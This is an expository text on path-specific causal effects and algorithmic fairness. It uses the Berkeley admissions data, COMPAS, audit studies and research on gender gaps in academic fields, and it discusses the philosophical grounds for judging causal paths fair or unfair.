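This is the formula for a group's overall admission rate, except that the admission rates can come from one sex and the spread over departments from the other. The exact counts for the six departments give these figures:

| Department | Share of men applying there | Share of women applying there | Men admitted | Women admitted |
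|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 5.9% | 62.1% | 82.4% |
| B | 20.8% | 1.4% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| C | 12.1% | 32.3% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| D | 15.5% | 20.4% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| E | 7.1% | 21.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% |
| F | 13.9% | 18.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |

For applicants who choose departments as men do but whom the committees treat as women, the calculation is

0.307 × 82.4 + 0.208 × 68.0 + 0.121 × 34.1 + 0.155 × 34.9 + 0.071 × 23.9 + 0.139 × 7.0 ≈ 51.6%.

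For applicants who choose as women do but whom the committees treat as men, it is

0.059 × 62.1 + 0.014 × 63.0 + 0.323 × 36.9 + 0.204 × 33.1 + 0.214 × 27.7 + 0.186 × 5.9 ≈ 30.2%.

Together with the actual rates for men and women, this makes four cases:

| | Apply where men apply | Apply where women apply |
|---|---|---|
| Committees treat them as men | 44.52% | 30.25% |
| Committees treat them as women | 51.62% | 30.35% |

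The total effect of being a woman is 30.35 − 44.52, or −14.2 points. The direct effect is 51.62 − 44.52, or +7.1 points, so the committees' treatment favoured women. The indirect effect is 30.25 − 44.52, or −14.3 points.

These two effects add up to −7.2 points, about half of the gap they were supposed to explain. The arithmetic is right, but the size of each effect depends on which group's figures are used to calculate it. The direct effect is +7.1 points for people who apply where men apply. For people who apply where women apply, changing the committees' treatment raises the admission rate by only 0.1 points, from 30.25% to 30.35%. The effect through department is −14.3 points at men's admission rates and −21.3 at women's.

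Most of the difference comes from department A, where the admission rate was twenty points higher for women. Nearly a third of the men applied there, so it contributes 6.2 of the 7.1 points when departments are weighted by men's applications. Only 6% of the women applied there, so it contributes 1.2 points when departments are weighted by women's applications. Under this second weighting, departments C and E subtract 1.7 points, because they admitted women at slightly lower rates than men and received over half of women's applications.

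The 7.1-point figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. More than half of that uncertainty comes from department B, where the admission rate of 25 women is used in place of the rate for 560 men. The figure also describes a change for one applicant at a time. Department A had limited places and probably could not have kept admitting 82% of women if nearly a third of them had applied there.

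### Why a path has no single contribution

The two direct effects, +7.1 and +0.1, correspond to different imagined changes. One starts with a man and changes only how the committee treats him. The other starts with a woman whom the committee treats as a man, and restores the treatment she actually received. Weinberger calls an effect "sufficient" if it is what one path would transmit on its own, and "necessary" if it is what would be lost by switching that path off while the other stayed on. The total effect is the sufficient effect of one path plus the necessary effect of the other:

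- +7.1 (committees' treatment alone) − 21.3 (department, added afterwards) = −14.2
- −14.3 (department alone) + 0.1 (committees' treatment, added afterwards) = −14.2

Adding the two sufficient effects can miss part of the total, as at Berkeley, or count part of it twice. Suppose a college rejects any applicant who has a woman's name or applies to a department that women choose, and admits everyone else. If all women choose such departments and no men do, each path alone would lower the admission rate by 100 percentage points. The two effects then add up to 200 points, although both paths together lower the rate by only 100.

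Weinberger (2022) concludes in *Path-Specific Discrimination* that a path's "contribution" is an ambiguous term. A path-specific effect measures what happens when a particular change passes along some paths and not others, so changing a man into a woman can give an effect of a different size from changing a woman into a man. A path therefore doesn't have a fixed share of the total effect that stays the same whatever happens along the other paths.

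The question being asked often determines which change to imagine, so the numbers aren't arbitrary. Women who suspect that the committees held them back want to know how they would have fared as men in the departments they actually chose. The relevant figure for them is 0.1 points, which is no sign that women lost out on average. For a man who wonders whether the committees would have preferred him as a woman, the relevant figure is 7.1 points. An auditor who reports either number as "the direct effect of sex" should also say whether it is based on the departments women chose or the ones men chose.

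Weinberger also asks whether discrimination lies in paths or in path-specific effects. This matters for interpreting the 0.1, which is an average across departments. Department A favoured women, while women did slightly worse in departments C and E, though by no more than chance could explain. If discrimination is an effect, the average suggests that the committees' treatment neither harmed nor helped women. If it is the presence of an objectionable path, the twenty-point gap in department A is a concern regardless of where most women applied, and women's losses elsewhere do not excuse it. In *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, a summary of a course he taught in Munich, Weinberger (2024) still leaves open whether path-specific effects are the right measure of discrimination and, if so, which ones.

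### If the department path is fair

Chiappa and Isaac's measure of unfairness depends on whether one classifies the path through department as fair. If it is unfair, both causal paths are objectionable, so they use the total effect. If it is fair, only the direct path counts, so they use the direct effect, calculated with men's choice of department.

| Path through department | Women's departments or men's | Measured effect on women |
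|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Does not matter | −14.2 points |
| Fair | Women's | +0.1 points |
| Fair | Men's | +7.1 points |

The same records and graph can thus show a fourteen-point disadvantage for women, no difference, or a seven-point advantage. Whether to report −14.2 or one of the other two figures depends on how the paths are classified, and that classification is an input to the calculation.

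Measuring a path that is only partly fair takes more information. Suppose social pressure explained half of the difference between men's and women's applications to each department. At men's admission rates, the part of the department effect due to pressure would then be half of −14.3, or about −7.1 points. The actual proportion would have to come from a study of how women chose their subjects.

The calculation also cannot separate the two arrows on the path. Pressure on women affects the arrow from sex to department, while a college that penalises the subjects women choose affects the arrow from department to admission. The path effect is −14.3 points in either case. To measure the college's part, somebody would have to say how many places a fair college would have given each department, then compare the resulting admission rates with the real ones.

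### One rejected applicant

A rejected woman can't learn from an average of 0.1 points whether she herself would have been admitted as a man. If the path through department is fair, her question is about *Y*(man, *D*(woman)), given everything known about her, including the rejection.

Chiappa and Isaac show how to answer it in a linear model. To put numbers on their method, suppose that a college scores each application and admits those with at least 70 points:

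score = 10 + 0.8 × marks + 2 × ease of entering the department − 5 if the applicant is a woman + anything else in the file

A woman has marks of 65, applies to a department with an ease of 3, and scores 68. The known terms add up to 10 + 52 + 6 − 5 = 63, so other things in her file, such as a good letter of recommendation, must have added 5 points. The analyst keeps her marks, her department and those 5 points, but removes the 5-point penalty for being a woman. This raises her score to 73, and she gets in. If the path through department is unfair too, the analyst also corrects for the effect of being a woman on her choice of department. If that effect lowers the ease of the chosen department by 1.5 on average, the correction adds another 3 points.

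This requires the equations themselves, not just a causal graph. The analyst also has to assume that the 5 unexplained points would have been the same for a man, for example because the same letter would have impressed the committee equally. The analyst cannot confirm this from the records, which contain only one decision on each file. If the committee discounted women's letters, the assumption would be false, but the average rates could stay the same.

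Without such equations, the data give only a range for how many women lost a place because of their sex. In department C, still assuming no confounding, 36.9% of men and 34.1% of women got in. At one extreme, every admitted woman would also have got in as a man, and only about 3% of female applicants lost a place because of their sex. At the other, none of the admitted women would have got in as men, and 36.9% of female applicants lost a place. The probability that a rejected woman would have been admitted as a man is therefore between 4% and 56%. Across the six departments, between 1.7% and 27% of all female applicants could have lost a place in this way, with enough others gaining one to leave the average at 0.1 points.

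*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) develops such ranges for the fraction of people whom a treatment in medicine or social policy makes worse off along each path. It shows that even a randomised trial can only bound this fraction. In one example, a treatment harms no one overall. For half of the population, the direct path turns a good outcome into a bad one and the indirect path then reverses the damage. For the other half, the direct path helps and the indirect path undoes the benefit. Each path therefore makes half of the people worse off at its own step, but the total effect is zero for every person, so measuring total effects would not reveal the harm.

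### When the data give only a range

Average path effects sometimes aren't identifiable either. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) defines a quantity as identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine a single value for it. If several values fit, the analyst can still look for the lowest and highest. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski derived such "worst-case" bounds for treatment effects with hardly any assumptions about confounding.

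Suppose Kruskal was right about a hidden cause of both department and admission at Berkeley, and that it is unrelated to sex. The total effect is still −14.2 points, because nothing confounds sex itself. But the 51.62% in the earlier table can no longer be trusted. It estimates the admission rate if committees treated people as women in the departments those people would choose as men, whereas the records show how committees treated women in the departments women chose. In the worst case, which the figures allow, everyone would have chosen a different department as a member of the other sex. The records then contain no information about the decisions in question, so the missing rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the direct effect anything from −44.5 to +55.5 points.

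Measurement is harder still when there are several mediators, because they may influence one another. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether errors in pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, affect which patients receive mechanical ventilation. Race may also influence ventilation through other measurements taken in hospital, and these may influence the oxygen readings. The researchers therefore compared the expected treatment of Black patients with what it would be if only the oxygen readings behaved as they would for White patients. They found little effect on how often patients received ventilation and a more pronounced effect on how long it lasted, though its size differed between two hospital databases.

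Their effect can be identified from the data only if the two groups of mediators are related in certain ways. It could not be identified if, for example, an unrecorded illness influenced both the oxygen readings and the other measurements. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen résumés, uses the same kind of formulas to separate two groups of mediators, so its estimates depend on similar assumptions.

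Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate a range for a path's effect when there may be hidden common causes. Their method searches through hidden causes and mechanisms that could have produced the data, computes the effect under each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The search is manageable because a hidden cause needs only a limited number of values to reproduce any pattern in the data, such as 17 when there are four yes-or-no variables.

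They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The range for the indirect effect of being male on the chance of a high-risk score was −5.8 to +17.4 points. Influence through variables such as earlier offences might therefore raise men's scores considerably or lower them somewhat. A worst-case range would be wider, because this one leaves out the most extreme 5% of results and depends on how the method weights the possible mechanisms.

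For race the range was much narrower, from 23.5 to 27.7 points, but it reflects little more than sampling error around the raw gap. The graph that Rho and colleagues obtained with the FCI algorithm and some background assumptions has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction. The entire 25-point gap between African-American defendants and others therefore counts as spurious, meaning that it comes from common causes. Rho and colleagues still argue that the spurious gap should count as unfair, because it appears in the output of an algorithm and nobody knows all the variables behind it.

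## Finding out what a path stands for in society

The −14.3-point effect through choice of department at Berkeley would be the same whatever led women to choose the departments they did. The arrow from sex to department does not show what happens between a girl's birth and her application.

### Four accounts of the choice of department

Perhaps the women who applied to crowded departments had long wanted to study those subjects. Evidence of this could include the courses they took as undergraduates, what they told interviewers about their plans, and where else they applied. A woman who applied in the same subject to five universities probably didn't choose it because of anything Berkeley did. The Berkeley table doesn't include any of this information.

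Schools and families may instead have steered women away from some fields, as Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell believed. These women might still show an early and sincere interest in the subjects they ended up with, so asking them what they wanted isn't enough. A researcher would have to find out which courses girls could take at school, what advice counsellors gave to boys and girls with the same marks, and whether women whose teachers had encouraged them in mathematics applied to different departments from other women. Interviews with women who had once hoped to become engineers would be especially useful, because admissions records show only that they applied to another department, or don't include them at all.

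The university itself may have discouraged women from applying to some departments. A department might print brochures that show only men, or have a reputation for treating its female students badly. It might even pay them less than equally qualified men. That would be blatant discrimination, but it would affect admissions through the choice of department, because women who heard about it would apply elsewhere. This could happen even if the admissions committee treated all applicants alike. The evidence would be in recruitment material, letters to applicants, payroll records and the recollections of women who considered the department but never applied, and who are therefore missing from its admissions records.

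It is also possible that women chose freely and the university cut places or funding in the departments they preferred. Supporting this account would require budgets, minutes of the meetings where administrators set them, and the number of places in earlier years. The table shows only how many people each department admitted for one autumn.

Comparing universities would help separate these accounts. Interests and upbringing should affect applications everywhere, whereas a hostile chemistry department should mostly affect applications to itself. If women made up 5% of the applicants to one chemistry department and 20% at similar universities, one would suspect the department. If they made up 5% everywhere, one would look at schools, at interests, or at something chemistry departments have in common. One could compare budgets in the same way. But the comparison can't distinguish interests formed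 freely from those produced by a discouraging school, and all four accounts could be partly true.

### When the cause is a policy

The account in which the university cut places is harder to represent than the others. The variables in the Berkeley graph are each applicant's sex, department and admission decision. A policy of underfunding the departments that women prefer is not a characteristic of any applicant. It is the same for all 4,526 people in the table, so it can't be correlated with anything in the data. Adding each department's budget as a column wouldn't help, because everyone who applied to the same department would have the same budget, and the new column would only repeat what the department column already shows.

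The effects of such a policy are in the data, but they look like facts about how hard each department is to enter. Redistributing the six departments' 1,755 offers shows how much these effects matter. The last column below gives the number of offers each department would have made if the university had distributed them in proportion to applications.

| Department | Applicants | Share who were women | Actual offers | Offers in proportion to applications |
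|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 601 | 362 |
| B | 585 | 4% | 370 | 227 |
| C | 918 | 65% | 322 | 356 |
| D | 792 | 47% | 269 | 307 |
| E | 584 | 67% | 147 | 226 |
| F | 714 | 48% | 46 | 277 |

Every department would then have admitted 38.8% of its applicants. If the committees had also ignored sex, men and women would have had the same overall admission rate, even with everyone applying to the same subjects as before. The path through department therefore depends on how the university distributed places as well as on where women applied. The actual distribution may still have been fair. Department F may have had few laboratories, or its graduates may have had poor job prospects. Few universities distribute places purely by demand.

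To investigate the policy, a researcher would have to change the unit of analysis, which is what each row of the data describes. Each row could be one department in one year, with columns for its budget, its number of student places and the share of women among its applicants. The researcher could then check whether departments lost funding after more women began to apply. That pattern would not prove that the rise in women applicants led to the cuts, because falling salaries in a profession might both drive men out of a subject and persuade the university to shrink it.

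Researchers call discrimination structural when it comes from an institution's rules or its distribution of resources rather than from how somebody handles an individual case. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a whole town drinks polluted water. Comparing the town's sick and healthy residents may reveal differences in diet and smoking, but researchers have to compare towns to detect the effect of the water.

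### Why women and men enter different fields

Researchers have proposed many reasons why fewer women than men enter some fields. *The Enduring Gender Gap in STEM*, a 2026 meta-analysis of people's confidence in their abilities in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), mentions abilities, relative strength in mathematics and verbal skills, career interests, values, role models, stereotypes and discrimination. It notes that some of these explanations attribute the gap to women's own choices. It also reports that women in the United States have earned most bachelor's degrees in biology since 1988 but have made no significant gains in computer science since 1984. Any explanation has to fit both trends, and a general lack of interest in science would not.

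For *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines*, Leslie, Cimpian, Meyer and Freeland (2015) asked American academics in 30 fields whether success in their own field takes a raw talent that nobody can teach. In fields whose members put more weight on this kind of brilliance, women earned a smaller share of the doctorates. Leslie and colleagues argued that this happens because a widespread stereotype associates brilliance with men.

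The explanation applies to the humanities as well as the sciences. Philosophy and psychology have much in common, but in 2020 women earned 27% of American doctorates in philosophy and 72% in psychology (Hannak, Joseph and colleagues, 2023, *Field-Specific Ability Beliefs as an Explanation for Gender Differences*). Leslie and colleagues also tested three rival explanations: long working hours, selective admissions, and a preference for working with systems rather than with people's thoughts and feelings. When they put these and the beliefs about brilliance into one statistical model, only the beliefs significantly predicted the share of women in a field. A field one standard deviation higher on those beliefs had a share of women about 0.56 standard deviations lower.

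The economists Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”* (2015), thought that mathematics explained the pattern better. They matched 28 of the fields with the average scores of prospective students on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. The share of women correlated at −0.79 with the mathematics score and at −0.58 with beliefs about brilliance. When they added the mathematics score, the verbal score and their ratio to the model, the coefficient for beliefs shrank from −0.51 to −0.16 and was no longer significant. They argued that stereotypes held by parents and schoolteachers matter more than those held by professors, because children absorb them early.

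In *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions”*, Cimpian and Leslie replied that the three test measures were too closely related to go into one model. A common index of this problem should stay below 10, and it averaged more than 1,100 in Ginther and Kahn's main models. Taken literally, one result of those models meant that raising the ratio of mathematics to verbal scores by one standard deviation would lower the share of women by 17 standard deviations. Cimpian and Leslie ran 22 other models that included test scores in some form, and beliefs about brilliance were a significant predictor in all of them.

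The reply is convincing about the main models but doesn't fully answer the objection. Ginther and Kahn had also run a model without the troublesome ratio, in which the coefficient for beliefs was −0.32 and not significant. Cimpian and Leslie ran a similar model and got −0.40, which was significant. They gave more weight to fields where the survey had measured beliefs more precisely, while Ginther and Kahn had given more weight to fields with more respondents. With only 28 fields, a choice like this can decide whether a result is significant.

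Ginther and Kahn also disagree with Cimpian and Leslie about causation, and better statistics wouldn't resolve this. Ginther and Kahn treat mathematical content as a confounder that keeps women away and also leads people in the field to believe in innate talent. Cimpian and Leslie suggest that the test scores may be partly a mediator. If girls hear that mathematics takes a gift that girls rarely have, they may do worse in it, and adjusting for their scores would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. As with the two graphs of religion and education, the correlations alone don't show which way the arrows point.

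Hannak and colleagues, who include Cimpian, followed individual careers instead of comparing fields at one moment. They combined career histories from ORCID, which keeps public profiles of researchers, with the 2015 survey. Among 86,879 academics who entered a new field, women were less likely than men to enter one that emphasised brilliance. In a larger group of 364,355, women were also more likely to leave such fields. A woman's chance of leaving was five percentage points higher in a field one standard deviation above average in its emphasis on brilliance than in a field one standard deviation below. For men the difference was 0.7 points.

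Academics in the survey had also rated how much prejudice women encountered in their field. When Hannak and colleagues allowed for these ratings, the difference between the sexes shrank by about 34% for entering fields and 40% for leaving them. This lends some support to the account in which departments themselves put women off. But the percentages are estimates of how much influence runs through prejudice as a mediator, so they could be wrong if something else affects both prejudice and women's careers. The survey also took place only once, in the United States, while the careers covered most of the world and more than sixty years.

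The evidence from children is less consistent. Bian and colleagues reported in 2017 that at about age six, girls begin to lose the belief that their own sex is brilliant. In one task, children heard about a "really, really smart" person and picked who it was from photographs of two men and two women. Six-year-old boys picked a man 65% of the time, while girls picked a woman 48% of the time. Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, repeated the task with 737 children in China and the United Kingdom and did not find the stereotype. In the Chinese group, whose average age was ten, 64% of girls and 67% of boys picked someone of their own sex. Most children of both sexes picked a man as the "really slow-minded" person.

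Li and Bates found large sex differences in career interests, with girls more drawn to nursing and boys to science and engineering. These interests were unrelated to whom the children thought smart. But *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, a review by Bauer, Poddar and colleagues (2025), who support the theory, cites studies that found the stereotype among seven-year-olds in South Korea and Japan. The failure to replicate weakens the claim that the stereotype takes hold in early childhood and then shapes what children want to become, though it doesn't refute the whole theory, because picking one of four photographs is a crude measure. Early differences in interests also don't show that upbringing is irrelevant, since an eight-year-old has already had eight years of upbringing.

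The newest experiments suggest that women pay more attention to how many women work somewhere than to whether the job calls for brilliance. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 1,680 adults. In one, 399 people read an advertisement for an imaginary job. It emphasised either brilliance or dedication and described the staff as either 75% men or 75% women. Women expected to feel more at home in a mostly female workplace where the job called for brilliance than in a mostly male one where it called for dedication. Men's answers hardly varied. In the fourth study, with 991 people, the effect of the staff's gender mix grew with the size of the majority.

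Rating imaginary jobs is very different from making a decision about graduate school, but if the result also applies there, it makes preference harder to distinguish from exclusion. A department that turned women away in 1950 could receive few applications from them in 1973 simply because it still had few women, even if it no longer turned them away. Those women would truthfully tell an interviewer that they preferred to study elsewhere. None of this research can establish what happened at Berkeley, which would take evidence about the women who were choosing departments at the time.

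### Sending out invented applicants

The direct path is easier to investigate by experiment. Records of real hiring are poor evidence about it because employers see more of each applicant than researchers do, so two applicants who look the same in the data may have looked different to the employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to answer more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded either White or African American.

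Résumés with White-sounding names received one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with African American-sounding names one for about every 15. A White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for White-sounding names and by less for African American-sounding ones. The names were assigned to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

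Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), did the same on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap of about two percentage points is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier experiment. The two gaps are closer in percentage points, because the earlier callback rates of one in 10 and one in 15 differ by only about three points. The gap also varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

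Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and some companies favoured men while others favoured women. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that sex made no difference, and could make the same mistake with Berkeley's average gap of 0.1 points.

These experiments actually make the name change that defined the direct effect at Berkeley. They isolate the path from the race or sex that a name suggests to the employer's first response, although critics dispute exactly what a name conveys. If someone had sent matched applications to Berkeley's departments in 1973, the results could have settled Kruskal's objection, because an applicant's state of residence can't influence a name assigned at random.

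The design leaves out everything that happens before the résumé exists, including how people get their qualifications. It also leaves out most of what happens afterwards. Kline and colleagues warn that such studies can miss bias that appears only later in hiring, or only against applicants with other levels of qualification.

The experiments also cannot show which jobs real people apply for, because the researchers decide where the invented applicants apply. If Black workers know which companies discriminate and avoid them, they will meet less discrimination than the invented applicants did, but they will also miss out on jobs there. A résumé experiment would not detect that loss, which would run along a path through choice of employer, like the path through department at Berkeley.

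### From a mechanism to a verdict

The epidemiologist Maria Glymour pointed out in 2006 that when researchers identify the mediators of an inequality, they affect whether people find it acceptable. Her example was depression, which is more common among women. If researchers conclude that women are "biologically programmed" for it, society may feel less obliged to reduce the difference. If harassment makes people depressed and women suffer more of it, society seems to have a strong obligation to reduce the harassment.

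The same can happen with the Berkeley graph. The path sex → department → admission looks like a matter of women's choices. Suppose somebody interviews former pupils and adds a variable:

sex → school counsellor's advice → department → admission

The path now looks like something other people did to women. The numbers haven't changed, and both graphs can be correct. But the shorter graph leaves out a step, so a reader who sees only that one may never think to ask about counsellors.

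Still, how a graph looks doesn't show whether a difference is acceptable. Poor eyesight is often inherited, yet hardly anyone concludes that a school owes nothing to a child who can't see the board. Concluding that a difference is acceptable because it is biological requires the further premise that nobody has to make up for natural disadvantages. Concluding that harassment creates an obligation also requires a premise, but it is easy to overlook because almost everyone accepts it.

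In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2025) describes how people draw opposite conclusions from the same disparity. When a student fails an exam, one observer blames the student's laziness and calls the result fair, while another blames bad teaching and calls it unfair. Lam holds that to determine whether an outcome is unfair, we need only know whether we would attribute it to the person or to the situation. This may describe how political opinions divide, but it doesn't settle the Berkeley case.

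Suppose research proved that school counsellors had caused the entire difference in where men and women applied. The cause would then lie outside both the women and the university. To judge whether the university's admissions were fair, one would still have to decide whether a university must avoid passing on disadvantages created by others or is responsible only for its own conduct.

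## Ethical grounds for calling a path fair or unfair

Computer scientists have developed several methods for finding unfair influence along causal paths and removing it from predictions. A university could apply any of them to the Berkeley records, but someone would first have to specify whether the path through department is fair.

### The classification as an input

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along "disallowed" causal paths. The user specifies these paths, because which ones are discriminatory is a "domain specific issue".

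Kilbertus and colleagues call the variables that the user marks as acceptable "resolving variables". The sensitive attribute influences these "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory", but the paper does not specify who "we" are.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths. They take as given which paths are unfair. They write in passing, without argument, that the effect of gender through department choice at Berkeley "is not unfair". A year later, Chiappa and Isaac wrote that the same path could be fair or unfair.

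In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use a business-necessity set, named after a doctrine in discrimination law, which marks each causal path 1 if it is allowed to carry influence and 0 if it is not. The sensitive attribute must have no effect on the prediction along a path marked 0, and should have the same effect on the prediction as on the recorded outcome along a path marked 1. They write that the choice of which paths to allow is "usually fixed through societal consensus and legal requirements".

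*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which extends Nabi and Shpitser's method to sequences of decisions, explicitly makes no attempt to defend any particular choice of paths. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the choice depends on the domain and on what the variables mean.

This division of labour is reasonable, since statisticians have no special authority on what universities owe their applicants. But the results depend heavily on which paths are judged unfair. To illustrate their method, Nabi and Shpitser predicted which defendants would reoffend, using data collected to study the COMPAS tool. They assumed that using prior convictions is fair even if race influences them, so they removed only the direct effect of race. Chiappa and Isaac discuss the same data and point out that American police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods,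 often ones where more non-white and poor people live. Race can therefore affect a person's number of prior arrests, regardless of what that person has done. An analyst persuaded by this would have to correct for a second path.

Whether to treat a path as fair or unfair by default is itself a moral choice. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a "skeptic viewpoint", on which every path from the sensitive attribute is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a "benevolent viewpoint", on which every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy for the attribute, such as a name. If nobody knows why women at Berkeley chose the departments they did, the sceptic objects to the path through department choice and the benevolent observer accepts it.

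Marking whole variables also fails to separate the acceptable and unacceptable parts of a path. If department is a resolving variable, the entire path through it counts as acceptable, including any part that comes from a university cutting places in the subjects women choose.

People who have to supply the classification need reasons for it, and philosophers, economists and lawyers have offered at least five kinds.

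### Who is responsible

Chiappa and Isaac distinguish the college's responsibility from society's. The argument for judging a college only by its own conduct is that institutions should answer for what they do, and an admissions committee cannot control what a teacher told an applicant when she was thirteen. If the committee also had to answer for the teacher, biased and unbiased committees could both fail a fairness test, and nobody could tell from the result which committee was biased and needed replacing.

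But every institution can offer the same defence. The university takes applicants as schools have prepared them, schools take children as parents have raised them, and employers take graduates as the university has trained them. A woman could lose a little at each stage and find nobody to blame for the total. The university also controls more than the committees' decisions. Berkeley set the number of places in each department, so it contributed to what a woman lost when a teacher steered her towards department F.

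Being responsible for causing a harm is also different from being responsible for putting it right. A fire brigade has to put out fires it didn't start. So even if the college did not steer women away from engineering, it may still be responsible for doing something about the result.

### Choice and circumstance

Another approach focuses on the applicant rather than the institution. People's own choices can fairly put them at a disadvantage, but circumstances they couldn't control can't. This explains why an applicant who missed the deadline has no valid complaint, but one whom the committee rejected for being a woman does.

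The economist John Roemer gave the idea a precise form in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He groups people with the same circumstances into types and compares each person's effort with that of others in the same type. Suppose pupils at a good school study 10 to 30 hours a week, and pupils at a bad school study 5 to 15. A pupil in the middle of the range studies 20 hours at the good school and 10 at the bad one. Roemer would say these two pupils have tried equally hard, because the gap between the two groups comes from the schools.

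By this standard, the whole path through department at Berkeley would be unfair, even if every woman applied to the department she liked best. Sex is a circumstance, so the overall difference between men's and women's applications is a difference between types, and no individual woman is responsible for it. Many people would reject that conclusion. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, for example, held people responsible for preferences they are glad to have, wherever those preferences came from. Roemer left it to each society to decide what counts as a circumstance.

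The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert start after that decision has been made. In *Unfair Inequalities in Health and Health Care* (2009), they divide causes into legitimate ones, such as lifestyle choices, and illegitimate ones, such as social background. They measure unfairness in two ways. The first measure is the difference that remains when the legitimate causes are held constant. The second is the gap between what people get and what they would get if the illegitimate causes were removed. If the choice of department is legitimate and unequal treatment by committees is not, the first measure is the controlled direct effect for each Berkeley department. The second is the direct effect of 0.1 points for the departments women chose, taking the committees' treatment of men as the norm.

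Whether people chose freely can matter to fairness even when two groups have equal outcomes. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires accountants by their scores on a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. The two effects are worth 14 points each and cancel out, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. They say that this might be acceptable if women leave willingly for other careers, but could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions drive them out.

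"Willingly" is hard to define here, because a discouraging school can produce a sincere preference. Every preference has causes, so if any outside influence turns a preference into a circumstance, almost no choices remain. If only some influences do, such as threats, lies and courses closed to girls, another principle is needed to distinguish them from the rest.

### Relevance to the purpose of the decision

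A building firm that tests applicants' strength will probably hire fewer women. Nabi and Shpitser find this path from gender to hiring acceptable because the work demands strength, but say that the same test might be discriminatory for accountants. Decisions have a purpose, and other people depend on the decision-maker pursuing it well. For example, patients would suffer if a medical school ignored how much chemistry its applicants knew.

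Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, applies the same idea to exams. If two groups differ in mathematical ability, different results on a mathematics question can be fair, because the question is meant to measure that ability. If equally able pupils get different results because the question assumes knowledge of a sport that only one group plays, the question is unfair. Suk adds that calling a path permissible requires "substantive and normative judgments" about what the exam measures and how people will use it.

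But relevance can't be sufficient, as Nabi and Shpitser's own example shows. They add a second path to the builder's graph, from sex through number of children to hiring, and disallow it, citing a consensus that "women should not be penalized in their career" for having to bear children. They do not claim that children make no difference to a parent's work, and a firm might well find that the number of children predicts absences.

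Decision-makers also help determine what is relevant. A law firm that expects its staff to work until midnight makes childcare relevant. At Berkeley, an applicant's choice of department was obviously relevant to which committee should read the application. This does not show that the university's purposes required 601 offers in department A and 46 in department F, and an administrator could easily describe those purposes to fit the offers.

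### Compounding an earlier injustice

Suppose an insurer finds that women whose husbands beat them die younger, and therefore charges them more for life insurance. Its figures may be accurate and relevant to its business, but the policy makes these women pay higher premiums because their husbands beat them.

The law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) addresses cases like this in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. She lists several ways past injustice might affect what people owe one another today. It may require them to build fairer institutions or compensate the victims, or it may limit how they can treat the victims. She develops the last possibility. Her principle is that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against it.

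Hellman distinguishes two ways in which past injustice gets into data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when a prejudiced teacher gives a girl lower marks than her work deserves. It can also create real differences in skills, health or wealth. Better measurement helps only with the inaccuracy. If schools kept girls out of advanced mathematics, some women really were less prepared for certain departments in 1973, and a perfectly accurate test would have shown it. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* argues that such differences can make a rule wrong even if the rule never mentions the group it harms.

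The principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. A medical school may have to reject an applicant whose school taught her no chemistry. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* explains that Hellman accepts that such cases exist. She thinks the reason still matters in practice in these cases, for instance by encouraging people to look for useful predictors that past injustice has not affected.

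One difficulty is that the principle applies very widely. Almost every skill depends on schooling, and schooling has been unjust in most countries. If nearly every path compounds some injustice, the principle is little help in separating fair paths from unfair ones until someone says how much weight each injustice deserves.

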